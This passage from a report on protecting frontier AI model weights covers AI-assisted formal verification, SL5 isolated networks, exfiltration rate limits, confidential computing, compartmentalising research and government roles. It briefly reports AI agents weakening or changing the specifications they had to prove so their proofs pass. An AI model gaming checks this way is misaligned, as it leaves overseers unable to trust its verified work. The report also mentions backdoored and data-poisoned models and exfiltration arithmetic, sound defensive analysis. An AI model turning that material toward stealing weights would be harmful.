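The old objection was that a company had to pay for the first proof and then for repairing it whenever the code changed. Slow repairs could also harm security, because a proof that takes months to repair delays urgent patches. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured repair times for 25 updates to xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and the longest about 12 hours, so at this scale a company could patch within a day and still have a complete proof.

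The objection therefore no longer holds for small, important programs, because a company that spends billions on computing can afford tens of thousands of dollars to verify its encryption. It is less clear whether the same is true of large programs. At $5 a line, verifying 40 million lines would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could pay. But the tools used for SymCrypt can't handle programs that do several things at once, as an operating system must, and nobody has written a full specification of Linux. The cost per line may also rise steeply with size, as it did for proofs written by people.

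People who can write and check specifications are now the scarce resource. Ho and colleagues warn that models still try to cheat by weakening the statement they have to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found early on that agents changed specifications to make proofs easier, so they kept specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files not to change.

### What a proof leaves out

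A valid proof can guarantee almost nothing. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem that files would survive a power failure. But it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every failure, so it didn't cover the files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither of them had read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether any work was unfinished. They have since fixed the theorem. The finished proof doesn't show that a program's secrets are hidden from other programs, which is the property that matters most for model weights.

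The model of the hardware can also be wrong. The xv6 project found an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, in a rule about how the processor updates its memory tables. Even when the model is correct, the manufactured chip may not match it.

AI systems pose a further difficulty because their accelerators read and write memory directly, and seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or well behaved. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict a device to certain parts of memory, but the IOMMU must then work and be configured correctly. Accelerator drivers are also large and change often. LionsOS's developers wrote their own network and timer drivers for a shop payment terminal, but reused a Linux graphics driver inside a virtual machine.

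Some of this software is starting to improve. Vander Stoep says Google is working with the chip designer Arm and the software company Collabora on a graphics driver in Rust. *LARK* (2026) uses AI agents and Lean to verify GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip. Kernels are much smaller than a driver, and an error in one is more likely to give wrong answers than to let an intruder in.

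Proving that the surrounding code is correct does not show that the AI model behaves well. Even a perfectly verified service will run a model that contains a backdoor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could prove what xv6 displays when a user types a simple command because a few lines can define the right output, but nobody can write such a definition for a good answer to a medical question.

### Redesigning a service that holds weights

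The following invented example applies these methods to a service that holds a model's weights and only answers questions. The goal is to keep outsiders from copying the weights.

At first, the service runs on an ordinary Linux server. The serving software, its third-party packages and the accelerator driver share the machine with a monitoring program and a remote login service for administrators. A serious flaw in almost any of these could let an intruder read the model's weights and send them out over the network.

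The redesign follows the helicopter's four steps. The company first moves everything into a virtual machine on seL4. It then removes the virtual machine's network connection, so that the serving software can exchange messages only with the gate, a small new program that is written in Rust and verified. The gate decrypts each question, checks the customer's credential, passes on the text and returns an encrypted answer of limited length. A separate network program carries the encrypted messages between the gate and the outside world. The company also removes the remote login and replaces the monitoring program with a few totals that the gate reports. Finally, it works out what an intruder could do from each part.

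| Part | Before: could it expose the weights? | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software and its packages | Yes | Can send data out only as answers through the gate |
| Linux and the accelerator driver | Yes | Same |
| Network software | Yes | Sees only encrypted messages |
| Remote login and monitoring program | Yes | Removed |
| Encryption and credential check | Yes | Still trusted, but small and verified |
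| seL4 and its settings | Not present | Trusted, with a proof of the kernel |
| Processor, IOMMU and firmware | Yes | Still trusted |
| System that builds and installs updates | Yes | Still trusted |

The trusted software is now far smaller. seL4 has up to 12,000 lines, and all the Rust code that Ho and colleagues verified has 16,700, which is more than the gate needs. The gate itself adds another 2,000 (an invented figure), for a total of about 31,000 lines. At the same 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read that in about four weeks, while Linux would take decades.

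An intruder who controls the serving software could still hide pieces of the weights in its answers. The limit on answer length slows this down but doesn't prevent it. The serving software also handles every question in readable form, so the intruder could put one customer's question into another's answer. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would prevent that, but it would take much more memory, because each machine would need its own copy of the weights. Someone who can physically open the server could get the weights without going through the software, so the weights also need protection in hardware.

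The redesign also makes daily work harder. Engineers can't log in to investigate a fault, so they must reproduce it on a test machine that doesn't hold the real weights. But they can update the serving software as often as they like without repeating any proof, because the design assumes that this software may be hostile.

A large model runs on many cores and often on many machines, but seL4's proofs cover only a single core. The company could instead put seL4 and the gate on a small separate computer between the model's machines and the outside network. The gate handles only text, so one core might be enough for a modest service. The separation would then depend on the cabling, and somebody would have to check that the model's machines have no other connection to the outside network. The easiest connection to miss is the management port on most servers, which lets administrators control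 a machine even when its operating system isn't running.

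## Protecting the model weights when other defences fail

An intruder might still reach the machines that hold a model's weights, for example through a forgotten management port, a backdoor in a supplier's update, or an administrator who could be bribed. At the highest security levels, designers therefore assume that an intruder already controls the host, the ordinary computer that passes work to the accelerators, and try to keep the weights out of reach even then.

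Software on the host can't protect the weights once other defences fail, because whoever controls the kernel can change or bypass it. RAND concludes that, from security level 4 (SL4) upwards, a company should stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware where the security of the weights depends on them, and build the important rules into special hardware. For example, a cable that can carry only a little data limits how fast the weights can be copied over it, no matter who controls the computers at either end.

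The company still has to trust some things, mainly the accelerator, its firmware and the people who approve the code that runs on it, but it no longer has to trust the host's operating system or the thousands of packages installed there.

### A network inside a network

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard applies this rule to a whole company. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models on an outer network cut off from the internet. This network can join several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links.

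The weight enclaves inside this network are for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training a model or answering questions with it, and they run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. The outer network has looser rules, so models that do research can write and run experiments there, in confined environments, before anyone has fully reviewed the code. An experiment that goes wrong may damage other research, but it should have no way to read the weights.

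Engineers call the separation from outside networks an air gap. An isolated network still needs a way to bring in data and equipment, and attackers have exploited this. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, got into isolated computers through hacked suppliers. Under the draft, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for poisoned training examples and text meant to manipulate a model. People then review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They want companies to record which version of the tools screened each piece of data, so the companies can screen it again when the tools improve.

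The links between sites are another weak point. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row on each link, from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware doesn't expose the traffic. This follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". But two makers may use the same algorithm, and a mathematical weakness like those that AI found in 2026 could then defeat both devices, so a company should also compare the algorithms. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even several good encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

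The buildings follow US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly secret information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Computers give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so metal shielding keeps those signals in. The racks in the enclaves also have their own shielded enclosures. Special power equipment hides similar clues in the electricity supply. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the protected area must run through hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual government rule.

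A company that fears only the theft of weights and keys can adopt fewer of these building rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. Soundproof walls, for instance, keep conversations private but do little to protect the weights.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft's last defence against theft is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. It is meant to work even if every other measure has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder. This is possible because the weights are very large, while most of what needs to leave an enclave, such as answers and measurements, is small.

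The table uses the same illustrative model as before, with a trillion weights that take up two terabytes. The last column uses RAND's suggested limit for SL4, under which all connections together can carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second for this model.

| What leaves | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 kilobytes per second | At 5% of the weights per year |
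|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights (2 terabytes) | 27 minutes | 231 days | 20 years |
| A compressed copy, at 4 bits per weight | 7 minutes | 58 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 3 minutes | 23 days | 2 years |
| A research note of 50 kilobytes | Instantly | Half a second | 16 seconds |

The second and third rows matter because a thief may not need a full copy. RAND points out that models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, and that even part of a model might be dangerous. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. On that assumption, a thief copying 100 kilobytes per second would need about three weeks instead of eight months.

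The limit must also apply to the combined output of all copies. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 100 kilobytes per second, an intruder who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, and stealing the full set again takes only 23 days.

As the last row shows, a limit on outgoing data can't stop the theft of research ideas or encryption keys, which are small enough to leave almost immediately. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and an intruder who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, needs only the key. The limit also doesn't prevent anyone from sabotaging the model or carrying a storage drive out of the building. It gives little protection against distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers and the limit has to let those through.

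RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Some thought such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The size of the service may explain much of this disagreement. A token, the piece of text that a model handles at a time, takes up about four bytes, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows 25,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, 500 people could use the model at once, which may be plenty for a research group. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second, and at that speed an attacker could steal the whole model in less than three hours.

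A company can work within a tight limit more easily by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The model could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, for weaker models on the outer network to carry out. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that the whole approach fails unless the necessary output is much smaller than the model. RAND adds that the approach may also stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

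### Chips that don't trust their host

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during this step. On an accelerator that met the draft's requirements, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The maker builds a secret key into each chip, which the host can't read. This key and the circuits around it are the *root of trust*, the part on which all the other protections rest. The chip accepts only firmware that the maker has signed.
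2. When the chip starts, it records which firmware and settings it is using and signs the record. This is the *attestation*. The owner of the weights checks it before sending anything secret to the chip.
3. The chip blocks the host from part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there. It encrypts any results before it lets the host read them. This is *memory isolation*, and the host can't override it, even with administrator rights.
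4. A large model needs many chips. They check one another's identity and *encrypt the links* between them, so that someone who taps a cable learns nothing useful. The recovery of a complete model from unencrypted traffic inside a computer, which Smith and Ingram describe, shows why this is necessary.

The code on the chip matters as much as the isolation, because the chip will protect an approved program from interference even if that program outputs the weights. RAND therefore recommends that the protected area run only audited, signed code that returns nothing but the model's answer.

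Confidential computing is especially attractive to a company that rents its chips, as Anthropic does at SpaceXAI's data centre. Gekker and colleagues say it could let a developer run its model on other people's hardware while keeping control of the weights. Their experts ranked it fourth among the most important AI security projects. In 2024, RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was valuable, although it wasn't yet ready for production on accelerators.

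Thiergart and colleagues describe several gaps in current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so that processor remains part of the trusted computing base even if the host's operating system doesn't. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the main processor out and has the accelerator control its own memory, but it is not a product that companies can buy.

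The chip makers' threat models also exclude physical attack, so a chip can work as promised and still leak the weights to someone who opens the server. In the laboratory, academic researchers with physical access to servers have broken commercial protections of this kind. This is a problem for a company that rents chips, because the provider's technicians can open the servers. Confidential computing protects the company fairly well from the provider's software and administrators, but less well from a technician with tools and time. A company that owns its chips can at least put them in a guarded and shielded room.

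Another gap is the *composition attack*, in which an intruder combines several approved operations to get a result that nobody approved. For example, copying data and returning a result may each be harmless, but together they could reveal something secret. Signatures don't prevent this, because every operation has a valid one. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the company's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method is practical for training and research.

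Even where the hardware works, it can be hard to use. Gekker and colleagues note that most current projects protect only finished models while they run, although training involves equally sensitive data and unfinished copies of the weights. Chips from different makers also lack a common form of attestation. The protected area hides its contents from the company's own staff, so they may struggle to monitor the system or investigate an incident.

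### A module that can't release the weights

General-purpose accelerators can run many programs, so their security depends on letting only the right ones run. A secure weight module would avoid this problem because it couldn't run any other programs. In its strictest form, it would be fixed-function hardware, with circuits that perform only a short list of operations and no operating system for an intruder to take over. It would accept questions and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights.

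In 2024, RAND proposed that Security Level 5 (SL5) include a device for model weights based on the hardware security modules that protect valuable encryption keys. Organisations that issue certificates for websites keep their most important keys in these modules, which sign certificates on request but never reveal the keys. In RAND's version, the weights themselves, and not just the key that decrypts them, would exist only inside a sealed case designed to resist physical attack. The model could still answer questions and undergo a restricted kind of further training. RAND considers this much safer than its other proposals, partly because no employee or group of employees could copy the weights.

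RAND knew of no such device when it made the proposal, and a tamper-proof weight module was still on Gekker and colleagues' list of projects to develop in 2026, ranked eighth in importance. A model is much harder than a key to put in a sealed box. If one module held 200 gigabytes (an invented figure), the two-terabyte model would need ten modules that constantly exchanged data at high speed, and the links between modules would need the same protection as the modules themselves.

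The designers would also have to decide how flexible the hardware should be. Circuits made for one model design may be useless for the next, but every added option gives an attacker something else to try. Further training is particularly difficult to support securely, because a researcher who can freely choose what to measure during training may be able to work out the weights from the results. RAND therefore wants the hardware to restrict those choices too.

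A perfect module would still answer questions from anyone with access to it. It wouldn't have stopped the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview, and it wouldn't prevent distillation either.

### What the isolation costs

The public can't reach any part of the outer network in the SL5 draft, so a company can't use it to serve customers. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could offer its models to anyone outside the company. RAND's answer was to keep training and research in an isolated network and serve customers from weight modules. Until such modules exist, a company that wants SL5 protection for its best model can't sell access to it, though it could still sell access to weaker models kept elsewhere. This may be acceptable if the company uses its best model mainly for internal research, which is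 the main case the draft covers.

Training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly and larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Suppose each exchange is as large as the two-terabyte model. A courier who delivers one drive per day moves an average of 23 megabytes per second, about 230 times as much as the limited link in the example. But at one exchange per day, a training run with 500,000 exchanges would take almost 1,400 years. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, but this would require methods that work with very few exchanges. Without such methods, the company has to fit the whole run into one building.

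The drives also create a new risk, because one drive can hold the entire model. RAND's stricter SL5 benchmark allows only storage devices with less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights, and it limits the data leaving the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month. The weights could leave only inside a weight module, so a company that followed RAND's rule couldn't carry its model between sites on ordinary drives.

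Research also slows down. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, which its rules forbid from SL3 upwards except on an isolated computer. It doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the software review at SL4, because they have so many dependencies. The company would have to secure these platforms at great expense or write its own. At SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, and if they lose a key to the weights, nobody can recover it.

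RAND makes one exception for researchers, who may run any code and see unlimited output on an isolated computer in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. This works because people can't memorise or write down much of a two-terabyte file. The arrangement suits small groups who need to experiment freely, but a company can't easily provide it for hundreds of people. Thiergart and colleagues would not allow it, because they ban interactive coding in the enclaves.

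Some of the draft's complications come from trying not to make staff relocate. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres. The draft allows secure offices in cities instead, so the company depends on long-distance links that, according to the draft, may be impossible to secure.

### Research ideas are harder to contain

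All these measures rely on the weights being large files in known places, which research ideas are not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. An insight may be a way of cleaning training data, a method for improving a finished model, or a trick that makes it run faster. It can exist in code, documents, slides and several people's memories at once, and a thief needs access to only one of these.

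Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A stolen model is useful immediately, but newer models will overtake it, whereas a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method can improve every model they train afterwards. A company therefore worries most about the theft of ideas when the thief is a rival developer or a state with its own AI programme.

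The researchers list 44 attack vectors against insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

| New vector | Would the weight protections help? |
|---|---|
| Getting an employee to reveal an idea in conversation | No |
| Former employees who remember what they learned | No |
| Reading someone's screen over their shoulder | Only inside the protected rooms |
| Surveillance from outside the building | Only inside the protected rooms |
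| Surveillance from inside the building | Partly, through bans on devices and checks on visitors |
| Poisoned training data that makes a model collect and leak ideas | Partly, through screening of new data |

The right-hand column is a rough judgement based on the SL5 draft. The recorder that OpenAI found behind a television belongs in the fifth row.

Experts rated several of the 44 attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including leaked passwords, wrong settings and former employees. These attacks rely on the company's own mistakes. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to know about it. At the fourth security level for insights and above, the researchers would ban coding assistants that run on outside servers.

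The main defence for secret research is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing the work so that nobody learns more than they need. At the second level, teams avoid sharing sensitive research widely. The third level adds formal groups with lists of members, and the fourth encrypts each group's work separately, so that even an administrator in one group can't read another's files. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to two of the most secret groups. The company also bans remote work on protected ideas, restricts travel and may provide living quarters on site.

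These rules would probably harm research more than the enclaves would. Researchers can do a lot of useful work without being able to copy the weights, but progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. Thiergart warned in the talk that the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against strong attackers and were expensive, but disagreed about whether the measures were worth the expense.

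To decide how strictly to protect an idea, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking how widely it applies and how soon others will find it or make it obsolete. A method that could improve several generations of models might justify a small, closed team, at least until someone else publishes it, but a trick that competitors will discover within weeks hardly justifies travel bans.

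## Ordering the work and dividing it between companies and governments

An AI company can revoke an old login in an afternoon, but constructing a shielded building or redesigning a chip takes years. The company has to plan around how long each measure takes as well as how much protection it gives. The table sorts the main measures by rough lead time.

| Lead time | Measures | What sets the pace |
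|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Revoking unused access to the weights, replacing old credentials, delaying package updates, checking each sandbox's connections | Staff time |
| About a year | Separating research from business systems, rebuilding or verifying software that can reach the weights, replacing old public-key algorithms | Engineers, and the need to keep the service running |
| Several years | Protected buildings, chips with the right security features, government-backed vetting, secure weight modules | Construction, chip design and sometimes new laws |

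Companies should start the slow measures before finishing the quick ones. The latest start date for any measure is the date the company needs it minus the time it takes. Suppose a company wants secure accelerators in January 2029, and a new chip takes three years from design to delivery (an invented figure). The company then had to agree on the security features with the chip maker by January 2026. Thiergart and colleagues stress that these features must be in the design before tape-out, when the maker sends the final design to the factory.

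The first steps of a slow project are often cheap. A company can survey sites, write security features into its chip contracts and draft vetting rules long before it commits to an SL5 facility.

### Whether SL5 can arrive in time

The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, with six months to switch it on. Its draft standard cites two forecasts to explain this schedule. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it expected to have automated researchers by 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one to two years from autonomously building its next generation, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

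If Amodei is right, the plan is too slow. Even if SL5 is available at the start of 2028 and a company starts switching it on immediately, the protection will begin in mid-2028, six months after the end of Amodei's range. If SL5 is available only at the end of 2029, the gap will be two and a half years. OpenAI's date leaves a better chance of having SL5 in time. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that on the "default path" SL5 will probably come after the automation of AI research.

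Both forecasts come from companies that benefit when investors expect fast progress, so they may be too early. But the security plan may also be too optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years, with active government support. Their study was published in July 2026, so SL5 would come in mid-2031 at the earliest. That seems more realistic than 2028, since Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

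Companies may therefore have models whose theft would be a top priority for a state, while their defences can stop only weaker attackers. Until those defences improve, a company could keep such a model at one site with very few staff, or delay building it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that the US government first build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

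Switching on SL5 takes six months, so a company that waits until tests show that a model can automate research will leave the model exposed for that time. Companies should instead choose an earlier warning sign and commit to acting on it.

### How experts ranked the work

Gekker and colleagues' study, *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 experts. The researchers interviewed five of them and compiled a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met at a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each subject.

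The study converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, because the scoring guide described a 5 as far more important than a 4. It then calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The table shows some of the 68 projects that the experts scored.

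| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Permission systems for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.0 | 0.12 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level attack tests | 18.0 | 1.27 |
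| Guidance on responding to incidents | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| Public collection of security tools and advice | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The most important projects tend to need governments or years of engineering, while the most cost-effective ones are mostly documents and shared resources. Auditing is one of only two projects in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A small team with a few months to spare would do better to choose from the cost-effectiveness list, and a government with billions to spend should start from the importance list.

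The formula also gives a lower score to work on popular subjects. It treats every effort on a subject as contributing equally, so if ten teams already work on confidential computing, an eleventh gets credit for only one eleventh of the benefit. That is too little if none of the ten is building what AI companies need.

The exact order of the projects means little, because one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by at least 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14). AI that writes more secure code came fifth, 5.9 points behind the leader, so a single changed vote could have put it first.

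The study discloses that several authors could also profit from its recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND had people without a financial interest review the paper and asked them to look for bias. The scores for auditing and attack tests still warrant more caution than the score for deterrence, because neither company sells deterrence.

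### Isolating the developer or repairing shared software

Most of the high-scoring technical projects would protect AI developers and their systems. Only one of the ten most important, AI that writes more secure code, mainly aims to improve software in general. This reflects a choice companies and governments have to make between isolating AI developers from an insecure internet and repairing the software everyone depends on.

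The best argument for isolation is that a company can do it without waiting for anyone else. Even if the rest of the internet stays as insecure as it is today, the company can decide which few machines may hold its weights, cut their connections and reduce the software it trusts to tens of thousands of lines of code. Isolation also helps against bribed employees, and with suitable buildings it can stop attackers who come in person.

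Repairing widely used software helps far more people than protecting one company's model weights. Removing a class of flaw from Linux protects AI companies, hospitals and power stations. It also limits what attackers can do with any AI model, including a stolen or published one. If OpenAI is right that advanced hacking skill will spread around the world, protecting one company's weights will only delay the spread.

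| Threat | Isolation | Repair of shared software |
|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights over a network | Strong protection | Some protection, since one remaining flaw may be enough |
| An employee copies the weights | Good protection if access is narrow | Little protection |
| An attacker uses AI against a hospital | None | Good protection if the hospital installs the updates |
| An intruder reads customers' conversations | Little, because the service must stay online | Good protection against software flaws |
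| A supplier delivers a doctored chip | Some protection | Almost none |

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The 48 open-source projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied have about 392 million lines of code, including the packages they depend on. At $5 a line, roughly what it cost to verify Microsoft's cryptographic code, a rough estimate for proving all of it correct is $2 billion. The real figure would probably be much higher, because large programs are harder to verify. But even at ten times that estimate, verifying the code would cost about as much as building the facilities.

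Skilled people may be harder to find than money. If five companies each built the security team RAND lists for SL4, they would need about 500 people in total, including 50 with first-hand experience of capable state attackers. Some of these engineers could otherwise repair operating systems and cryptographic libraries. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are already recruiting from the intelligence agencies, whose help they also need.

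Whether to put isolation or repair first depends partly on which danger seems greater. Isolation should come first if the main fear is that a rival state will steal a model, and repair should if it is AI-enabled attacks on the public. In either case, work can start with the shared software that even an isolated system depends on, such as its kernel and encryption. Repairing these parts would strengthen the isolation and also help everyone outside the system.

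It seems reasonable for AI companies to pay for isolating their model weights, since they created and own the target. Public money is better spent on shared software, because the public benefits from it.

### Why companies may spend too little

Security slows companies down. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an intrusion. If a training cluster costs $10 million a day (an invented figure), stopping it for two days to investigate a suspicious login costs $20 million, and most such alerts will turn out to be harmless. Nevo adds that a company may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

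Much of the harm from a breach also falls on people outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a company's model and keeps it for use in a war. The company's profits don't suffer until the war begins.

For example, a measure might cost $100 million and reduce the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it $50 million on average, so the company loses money by paying for it. If a theft would also cost other people $20 billion, the measure saves the company and those people a total of $1.05 billion on average. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes this "incentive problem" as one reason protecting weights is so difficult.

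Shared code has a similar problem because nobody owns it. If repairing a library costs $1 million and saves each of 1,000 companies $10,000, the companies save $10 million in total, but no single company saves enough to cover the repair.

There are good reasons to be less pessimistic. Model weights and research ideas are among an AI company's most valuable property, so their theft would hurt the company too. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft. A large company may also gain enough from a safer software library to pay for the repair, even though its competitors benefit. Anthropic did something like this in Project Glasswing, although the $4 million it gave to open-source security groups is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre.

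In response to the worry about speed, Nevo says that companies can prepare for SL5 without switching it on. This makes preparation easier to accept, but when the time comes to switch on SL5, each company will still have a reason to wait for its rivals. Companies would be more likely to act if they had agreed beforehand on what would trigger the switch, or if a government required them all to switch together.

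### What governments could add

**Public funding.** Nevo wants the US government to own the SL5 facilities and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Under the same proposal, the NSA and CISA would develop better ways to audit AI companies' code and its dependencies, and share them with the companies. DARPA would expand TRACTOR, its programme for translating C into Rust, and find ways to replace insecure packages with verified ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest other incentives, such as tax relief and promises to buy from companies that reach a given security level.

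**Threat information.** Intelligence agencies may know which companies a foreign state plans to attack and how. The companies can use this information only if some of their staff have security clearances or the agencies remove the secret details. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center to bring such information together.

US intelligence agencies already cooperate with some AI companies. In December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The CIA briefs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI work, a programme that was secret until The Washington Post reported it (TechSpot, 2026, *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). Briefings for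 a few large companies don't directly help the volunteers who maintain shared software, so the agencies should also warn them when a state is preparing to attack their packages.

Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and the logins of real employees. Private testers lack the legal authority or the tools to do some of this. But an agency that uses a zero-day in a test may want to keep the flaw secret so that it can use it again, while everyone else running the software needs a patch. The rules should therefore specify when the agency must tell the software's maker.

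**Deterrence.** The experts' top priority was a national policy on how the United States would respond to theft or sabotage, for instance with sanctions. No company can do this itself. Gekker and colleagues say the government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. Deterrence is also weak against a theft that nobody notices, so it can't replace good monitoring.

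These proposals have less independent support than they might appear to have. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, wrote the proposal for a "sprint", and is a senior author of the priorities study. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Gekker and Omer Nevo.

### Secrecy, power and dependence

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) shows how government help can turn into control. He reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause some of their research on encryption, partly because officials feared China might steal it. He also says the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the overall approach smart.

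The NSA denies slowing technology down, but it didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

There are good reasons to keep an unpatched weakness secret, but secret rules about which models a company may release are much harder to justify. When the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous, because its maker had poor security, or because the company had fallen out with the government. The government could publish its criteria and the number of models it has delayed without revealing any weakness.

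A company that relies on an agency for warnings, vetting and secure buildings may also find it hard to refuse that agency's requests. The power to make such requests is already concentrated. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the official who heads the intelligence agencies also leads the president's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told AI companies to report incidents.

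Government-owned facilities would go further, because one government could control the buildings that house the most capable models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes making a secure new data centre part of an offensive effort to disrupt rival countries' AI projects. Its argument for starting early is sound, since chip designs "can't be reworked overnight". But using the data centre this way would give those countries another reason to attack it.

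Gekker and colleagues propose that a joint board of government and industry oversee the partnerships, so that neither side dominates. That would help, but the board would also need members who represent customers and the wider public, because companies and agencies may both prefer secrecy.

Governments can also withdraw their support. A five-year project that starts now will need funding under at least two US presidents, and Gekker and colleagues warn that changes of leadership and budget could interrupt it. A company that expects to move into a government facility in 2031 should therefore keep improving its own defences until then. Shared software is less exposed to this risk because repairs to a library remain in place after the funding ends, although someone still has to maintain it.

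## Testing whether the security claims hold

Someone has to check whether spending on security has made an AI model harder to steal. This is difficult for outsiders, because a well-protected company and a badly protected one can look the same for years.

### Why a clean record means little

A company with no known breach may have kept everyone out, or it may have missed an intruder. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Companies may also notice a breach and not disclose it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of this only in 2024, from The New York Times.

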